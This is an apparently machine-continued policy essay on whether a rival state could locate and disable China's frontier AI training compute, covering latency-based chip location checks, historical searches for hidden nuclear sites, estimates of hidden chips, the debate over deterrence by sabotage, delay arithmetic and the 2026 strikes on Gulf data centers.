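The government could learn more if the chips transmitted their location. Nvidia is developing a way to track Blackwell and later chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the government consult chip companies and security experts about "chip security mechanisms", which suggests lawmakers hadn't settled on a design.

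One possible method measures how quickly a chip replies:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away.

A server in Singapore could time a chip's replies to confirm that it was still in neighbouring Johor. If smugglers moved the chip to Ulanqab, about 4,500 kilometres away, each reply would take at least 45 milliseconds.

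Location reporting would be much better at showing that a chip had left Malaysia than at showing where in China it had gone. The new owner could disconnect the chip from the internet, which would alert the exporter but not reveal the chip's location. Location reporting would still detect the trick The Information described, in which dealers let inspectors see the servers in a permitted country and then dismantled them for shipment to China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom" data centers. Location reporting wouldn't apply to Huawei's chips, and many of the Nvidia chips already in China may be unable to support it.

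In its campaign for the Chip Security Act, the CAIS Action Fund claims that the United States controls 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%. Pilz and colleagues found the same shares in a dataset covering only 10–20% of the world total, so the Fund seems to be relying on incomplete public data to argue for better government information.

### Earlier searches for hidden weapons sites

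In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The plant wasn't yet running, and American officials said they had followed the project for years. Intelligence agencies can therefore find a buried site before it opens, even in a hostile country.

An intelligence agency could easily be certain that a Chinese campus is full of AI chips but unsure what they are for. The United States faced a similar problem in Syria. American analysts had noticed a large building in the eastern desert but became sure that it was a nuclear reactor only in 2007, after Israel shared photographs taken inside. George W. Bush wrote in *Decision Points* that the CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it couldn't find the other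 facilities a weapon would require. Bush declined to bomb the site, and Israel destroyed it that September.

The clearest intelligence failure was in North Korea. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. The centrifuges were in an existing building, so there was little new construction to see. AI chips that a Chinese developer put into an old data center would be hard to detect for the same reason.

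American agencies made the opposite error in 2002, when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Analysts who expected weapons had read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Someone who expects a secret training run could misread an empty data center campus with a few cooling fans running in the same way.

China's missile silos show that governments may know things before the public does. In June 2021 the *Washington Post* reported that Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers in California, had found 119 silos under construction in commercial satellite images. After other researchers found a second field, the US military's Strategic Command said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. The case also shows that patient outsiders can find such sites by searching images of empty desert. Eveleth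 later examined why experts had misjudged China's nuclear expansion. The blog Rukor treats their misjudgment as a case of reasonable assumptions that turned out to be wrong.

Large data centers should be easier to find than most of these sites. Fordow's designers planned for about 3,000 centrifuges, which use far less electricity than a 100-megawatt data center. Data centers also involve commercial landlords, thousands of workers, and chips from a handful of manufacturers. Most of the companies aren't trying to hide them.

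It is harder to prove what a data center is used for than to identify nuclear material or a missile silo. Inspectors can identify enriched uranium from a few particles on a cloth, but training a model leaves no such residue. A missile silo has hardly any innocent uses, while China has hundreds of data centers with ordinary tenants. Intelligence about a silo also remains useful for years. A data center can switch between training models and serving them to users, so an assessment of whether it is training a frontier model might be wrong by the following week.

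### How likely is a covert project to be found?

Most published estimates concern how much computing a country could hide under a hypothetical treaty limiting AI, so they are only a rough guide to what the United States could find in China today.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a crude upper limit on the number of AI chips in hidden clusters. Epoch AI could name the owning company for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million worldwide that might be in hidden clusters. That limit isn't very reassuring, because a million chips is almost nine times as many as Horinger has (about 113,000).

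Their conclusion that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts depends on one image classifier, which detected every site above that size in its sample and missed four smaller ones. They also note that a rival can use satellites without permission, but needs access to airspace to fly aircraft and the cooperation of utilities to read electricity records. China would be unlikely to grant either to a government considering sabotage.

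The AI Futures Project gives the most optimistic figures in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centers. The team estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most are in data centers too big to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead inspectors to most of the rest.

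A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the corresponding estimate for cheating. If China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and both sides are competent, the estimate is that China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is as high as 1.5 million H100e because the scenario assumes far more chips than exist now. The same shares of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. The top of that range is more than three times the estimate for Horinger.

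The team acknowledges substantial uncertainty and says its members had different intuitions about covert projects. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that many of the plan's verification systems don't exist yet. There is also no agreement, and without declarations and inspectors, the United States has no good reason to expect to trace anything like 98.5% of China's chips.

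Nuclear inspection provides another way to think about the odds. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the risk that a secret weapons programme escapes discovery over a period of T years:

R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(D)] dt

Here λ is the number of secret attempts expected per year, and Pr(D) is the chance of detecting one. That chance depends on an index of whether detection or concealment technology is ahead:

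Pr(D) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4 × index))

If the two technologies are level, the index is zero and the chance of detection is 50%. The chance rises to 90% when detection is ahead by an index of about 5.5. If one secret attempt is expected every ten years, the expected number of undetected programmes over a decade is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

The 90% figure is the International Atomic Energy Agency's target for detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material, not a measured success rate for finding secret plants. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for AI data centers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits rather than by measurement.

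Combining several kinds of intelligence should improve the odds of finding a hidden site, but how much depends on whether they tend to fail together. If images, intercepts and human sources each had a 50% chance of exposing the site, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. But a developer careful enough to hide its cooling would probably also watch its staff and keep its messages off ordinary networks. The failures would then tend to coincide, and the chance would be lower, perhaps not much above 50%.

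## Could a rival be confident of disabling China's frontier training?

A government that had found a Chinese training site would still have to judge whether disabling it would stop the training, for how long, and at what risk of war. These questions matter mainly because of the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that states can keep each other's AI projects in check by threatening to sabotage them.

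### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state that had superintelligence before anyone else could dominate its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
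2. The rivals would see this coming and treat it as a threat to their survival.
3. They would sabotage the project before it was finished, starting with covert measures and moving to open attack if those failed.
4. Every state can expect this, so none gains by making an all-out bid for superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished. In an appendix, the paper denies advocating attacks.

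Most of the debate is about China sabotaging an American project, because the United States leads in AI. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

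That figure doesn't carry over to an American attack on China. Chinese developers were about six months behind American ones between 2022 and 2025, according to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, so Washington has had less reason than Beijing to fear its rival's progress. That might change if Washington thought a Chinese company was about to automate AI research, which could turn a small gap into a large one.

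The argument depends on each rival having enough visibility into the other's AI projects and enough ability to sabotage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both as conditions of stability. Hendrycks and colleagues think both conditions hold. They think AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage, and that burying data centers would be slow and expensive. They also list chips of unknown location as worth measuring. Most of China's AI compute can't be located from public sources, so China would do badly on that measure.

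### Objections and replies

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold questions the assumption about visibility. A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. The cluster behind it had about 2,000 H800s, so a search for the biggest campuses would not have singled it out.

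In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their framework, and that the framework would at least encourage inspections and other transparency. That may be right, but it doesn't make a government more confident today that it has found the right building.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also finds the plan circular. A state is supposed to get its rival to accept inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but it may need those inspections to know which projects are dangerous. It could instead threaten something else the rival values, but that would be ordinary coercion and would carry a greater risk of war.

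Other objections concern what sabotage could achieve. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could rebuild, move its training to another site, or spread it across several. If the attacker isn't confident of success, its threat becomes less credible. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's author has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. Such exercises are weak evidence because their designers decide how well sabotage works.

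Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily. Protecting the hardware would take time and money that a developer could have spent on research, so a threat could slow the developer even if nobody carried it out.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the research organisation RAND, argue that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and concede that some states might race anyway, but they argue that threats could still push those states towards less dangerous research.

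The risk of escalation is the hardest objection to answer. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and an attacker could not safely assume that China would be more restrained. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend using gradually stronger measures so that each side has a chance to stop. They also think a threat can work without a precise red line. For example, no state has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has not said exactly how it would respond.

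Their replies make a fair case that an uncertain threat can influence a rival, but a much weaker one that an attacker could be confident of disabling anything in particular.

### How much confidence each aim needs

A rival might want to threaten costly damage, delay a particular training run, or end China's ability to train frontier models. Its chances of success differ enormously among these goals.

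Suppose a developer trains at five separate sites, and a rival has a 90% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the rival's chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For ten sites, it is 35%. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, the rival would need about a 99% chance of finding each one.

Finding a site is also not enough. The rival has to recognise that the site is being used for training, and then the attack has to work. If these each have an 80% chance, the chance of disabling a given site falls to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. The percentages are invented, but they show how quickly confidence drains away:

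| Aim | What the rival needs, out of five equal sites | If finding a site were enough | If it must also identify and disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten costly damage | At least one | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| Delay the run severely | At least four | 92% | 30% |
| End the capability | All five, and more besides | 59% | 6% |

A rival needs to know little about where China trains its frontier models to threaten costly damage, because public sources already show where several expensive Chinese campuses are. But threatening one of these campuses may do little to deter training if it mostly serves corporate customers.

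Delaying a run requires current knowledge of that run, because a campus can switch from training to serving users.

These calculations treat each search as a separate roll of the dice, but the errors are likely to be related. A rival that doesn't recognise one converted warehouse will probably overlook others like it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival's methods suit the way the developer hides its sites, in which case it finds each one 99% of the time. Otherwise it finds each only 54% of the time. The average is still 90%, but the results for ten sites change a lot:

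| Result for ten sites | Independent errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| The rival finds all ten | 35% | 72% |
| The rival misses three or more | 7% | 18% |

Related errors therefore make both complete success and serious failure more likely. A cautious government would worry about serious failure, because it would then have started a conflict and left much of China's frontier training intact.

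The rival also wouldn't know which case it was in. An agency that has found nine sites has to guess whether there are nine, ten or fifteen in total.

The rival could improve its odds by attacking every suspicious site, but most of those might have nothing to do with frontier training. In the earlier example of 100 campuses, attacking every campus flagged by outside signs would hit twice as many without frontier training as with it, and China might see the strikes as a general attack on its economy.

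### How long a delay would last

If a developer lost 80% of the compute for a four-month training run at the start and could replace none of it, the run would take 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 months. If the loss came halfway through and the developer had a saved copy of the work, the remaining two months of training would take ten months.

But a developer would try to replace the chips. If the replacements arrive before the run finishes, the delay has a simple form:

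Delay = share of compute lost × months until replacement

| Share lost at the start | Total time with no replacement | Delay if replaced after 6 months | Delay if replaced after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 3 months | 4 months (the run finishes first) |
| 80% | 20 months | 4.8 months | 14.4 months |
| 95% | 80 months | 5.7 months | 17.1 months |

If replacement chips arrived after six months, destroying 95% of the compute instead of 80% would add less than a month to the delay. For a rival that only wanted a delay, finding the last site would therefore matter less than how quickly China could obtain more chips. Destroying 80% of the compute would meet Delaney's six-month threshold only if replacement took at least seven and a half months.

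China might well manage it faster. A run with twenty times as many chips as DeepSeek-V3's would use about 38,000 H100e, 80% of which is about 30,000. Huawei would make that much in under two weeks at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026. If new chips take about four months to install, and the government gave this developer priority, the delay would be around three and a half months. A developer that could take over another company's existing cluster might lose only a few weeks.

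China would also recover from a much larger loss sooner than its size suggests. The three campuses with the best public estimates have about 236,000 H100e between them, which equals a little over three months of Huawei's expected production.

These estimates probably understate how hard replacement would be. Chinese factories already can't meet demand, so every chip that goes to a damaged project leaves another company short. Smuggled Nvidia chips would be even harder to replace. A developer that depends on Blackwells, as an American official said DeepSeek did, might have to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips or wait a year or more for another supply. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years.

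### What would survive

Some of what China has gained from training would survive any attack on data centers. A finished model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, which fits on a single portable drive. The extra data needed to resume training brings the total to about 16 terabytes, which fits in a small box of drives. A developer that copies its work to another city would lose only hours or days of training. People around the world already have copies of the models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have released.

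The engineers would also remember which designs worked and which expensive experiments they didn't need to repeat, so a second attempt could cost less than the first.

The unlocated chips matter most if a rival wants to end China's frontier training. If the rival destroyed every chip that public sources have located, around 80% of the AI compute in China would remain. Much of that is in small clusters or poorly suited to training, but one run of 38,000 H100e would need only about 2% of the national total. Combining several clusters for that run would require multi-site methods that Chinese developers have not yet publicly shown at that scale. A rival with good secret intelligence might have located far more chips than public sources have, but China could still assemble one large run unless the remainder was very small.

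Computing capacity abroad is a less dependable reserve, because Chinese companies could lose access to much of it as soon as a conflict began. It would be most useful before anyone had decided to stop a Chinese developer's training.

### What favours an attacker

A frontier run is still more exposed than these numbers might suggest, because developers prefer to train on one large campus, which depends on its grid connection and cooling. Delaney considers AI compute very centralised at present and fairly easy to sabotage. If a rival learned from a good source that a run was on one campus, it would have to be right about only that site on one date, rather than about five or ten sites.

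Chinese developers also have less spare compute than American ones. Losing 100,000 H100e would be a nuisance to the largest American companies but could remove most of the compute available to one of the smaller Chinese developers. If a few months decided the race, even a short delay might help the attacker a lot.

Sabotage could also harm a project without stopping it. Delaney suggests that an attacker might tamper with a training run or merely claim to have done so. A government that couldn't rule out tampering might hesitate to use the model in its armed forces. For this, an attacker would need access to the project more than a complete map of its buildings, so spreading the project across many sites would give only limited protection.

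These strengths make it plausible that a rival could seriously set back a known training run, but they would help much less with permanently ending China's frontier training. A rival would have to repeat its attacks as China rebuilt, and after the first attack China would have strong reason to hide and protect its sites better.

### Data centers hit in the Gulf

Nearly all of this was theory until early March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, soon after the United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from firefighting (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

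The effects lasted much longer than the few months that a well-supplied developer might need. In mid-September Amazon announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, which are groups of data centers each meant to keep working if another group fails. Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. The company was still replacing equipment and promised an update on restoring services "in the coming months".

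Spare sites in the same region had not been enough to prevent permanent data loss. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* notes that the usual backup between zones has limits when an attack damages several facilities at once. Because one attack can damage several sites in a region, ten sites that depend on the same region give less protection than ten that can fail only for different reasons.

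Even so, most customers recovered by restoring backups or copying data to other regions. A determined attacker had put sites out of action for more than six months but barely slowed Amazon as a whole. The company plans to spend $220 billion this year, mostly on new infrastructure, and its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter.

Amazon's experience could understate or overstate how much an attack would disrupt training in China. Its sites ran ordinary cloud services, which are easier to move than a training run using tens of thousands of connected chips. But the slow recovery may be due as much to the war as to the damage. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, as TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported. A company has little reason to rush expensive equipment to a place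 that may be hit again, whereas a government that considered a model vital to national security would accept more risk and cost.

The attacks also changed what others were willing to build. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi but hadn't signed a lease by September. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the Emirates were considering underground data centers. A first attack on Chinese sites could similarly change what China builds, which would make a second attack harder.

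The Gulf strikes provide little evidence about escalation between nuclear powers. Iran was already at war and hit buildings in countries much weaker than China. It also didn't have to work out what the buildings were for, since any prominent American data center would serve its purpose. The strikes are therefore not a precedent for a peacetime attack on a Chinese training run.

### Does opacity restrain a rival or frighten it?

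A rival that doubts it can find the right sites may decide not to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe deliberate opacity as a possible American strategy, in which the United States would protect its data centers, make it hard for China to judge their progress, and promise massive retaliation. China could do the same, though its current secrecy has simpler causes, including American sanctions and companies' wish to keep their plans private.

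Opacity can also frighten a rival into acting. In AI Frontiers, Arnold describes a spiral in which each government fears that the other will strike if it thinks superintelligence is close, so each has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly expect an opaque and heavily protected race to cause panic. MIRI thinks uncertainty could produce either caution or worst-case thinking.

Much depends on what is hidden. Hiding the location of chips mainly lowers a rival's confidence that an attack would work. Hiding progress mainly raises its fear of what the chips might be producing. A simplified calculation shows how these can pull against each other. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that a Chinese project will soon become a grave danger, and a 60% chance that an attack would stop it:

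| Situation | Chance that the project is dangerous | Chance that an attack would stop it | Chance that an attack averts the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| China hides its sites, and fear rises a little | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| China hides its sites, and fear rises a lot | 30% | 30% | 9% |

All the figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the consequences of a failed attack, but it shows that harder targets could make an attack more tempting if the secrecy caused enough alarm. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise worries about the moment when either country thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence. He proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

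A country might be able to make its AI compute harder to destroy by hiding its location, and cause less alarm in doing so, if rivals could easily follow its progress. Nuclear submarines are a similar case, because each side knows roughly how many the other has but not where they are. China's progress is easier to follow than one might expect, because its leading developers publish many of their models. But published models don't show what the developers are training now, and the developers could stop publishing at any time.

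The analogy would not satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues, who want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that nobody can race ahead safely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the American AI industry to become more resilient, partly because they think this would deter conflict. The disagreement depends largely on how much power the first superintelligence would bring. If it would bring permanent dominance, rivals seem to have a reason to attack a project before its protection is complete. If rivals could catch up or defend themselves, protection gives everyone more time to think.

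Protecting sites against covert attack could also leave a frightened rival with only the most dangerous option, an open military strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening such strikes.

China benefits from opacity, which makes its companies harder to sanction and leaves a rival unsure whether any attack would be worth the risk. Opacity also gives China some freedom to exaggerate or conceal its strength.

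The disadvantages of opacity for China are less obvious. China can't easily prove that a huge new campus will only serve chatbots, even when this is true, and a half-empty data center built to please local officials may look like a secret project. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a refusal to allow transparency, combined with heavy protection, as confirmation of hostile intentions. Under that rule, a company that moved its servers into a mountain to save on cooling could add to suspicion of the whole country. Opacity would also make it harder for China to show that it was keeping an agreement to limit training, and therefore harder to persuade the United States to make one.

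The risk of retaliation, as well as China's opacity, restrains Washington. American AI compute is much easier to find than China's, and the largest American site alone has about three-quarters as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025. An American president who ordered an attack on Chinese data centers would have to assume that China already knew where to retaliate.
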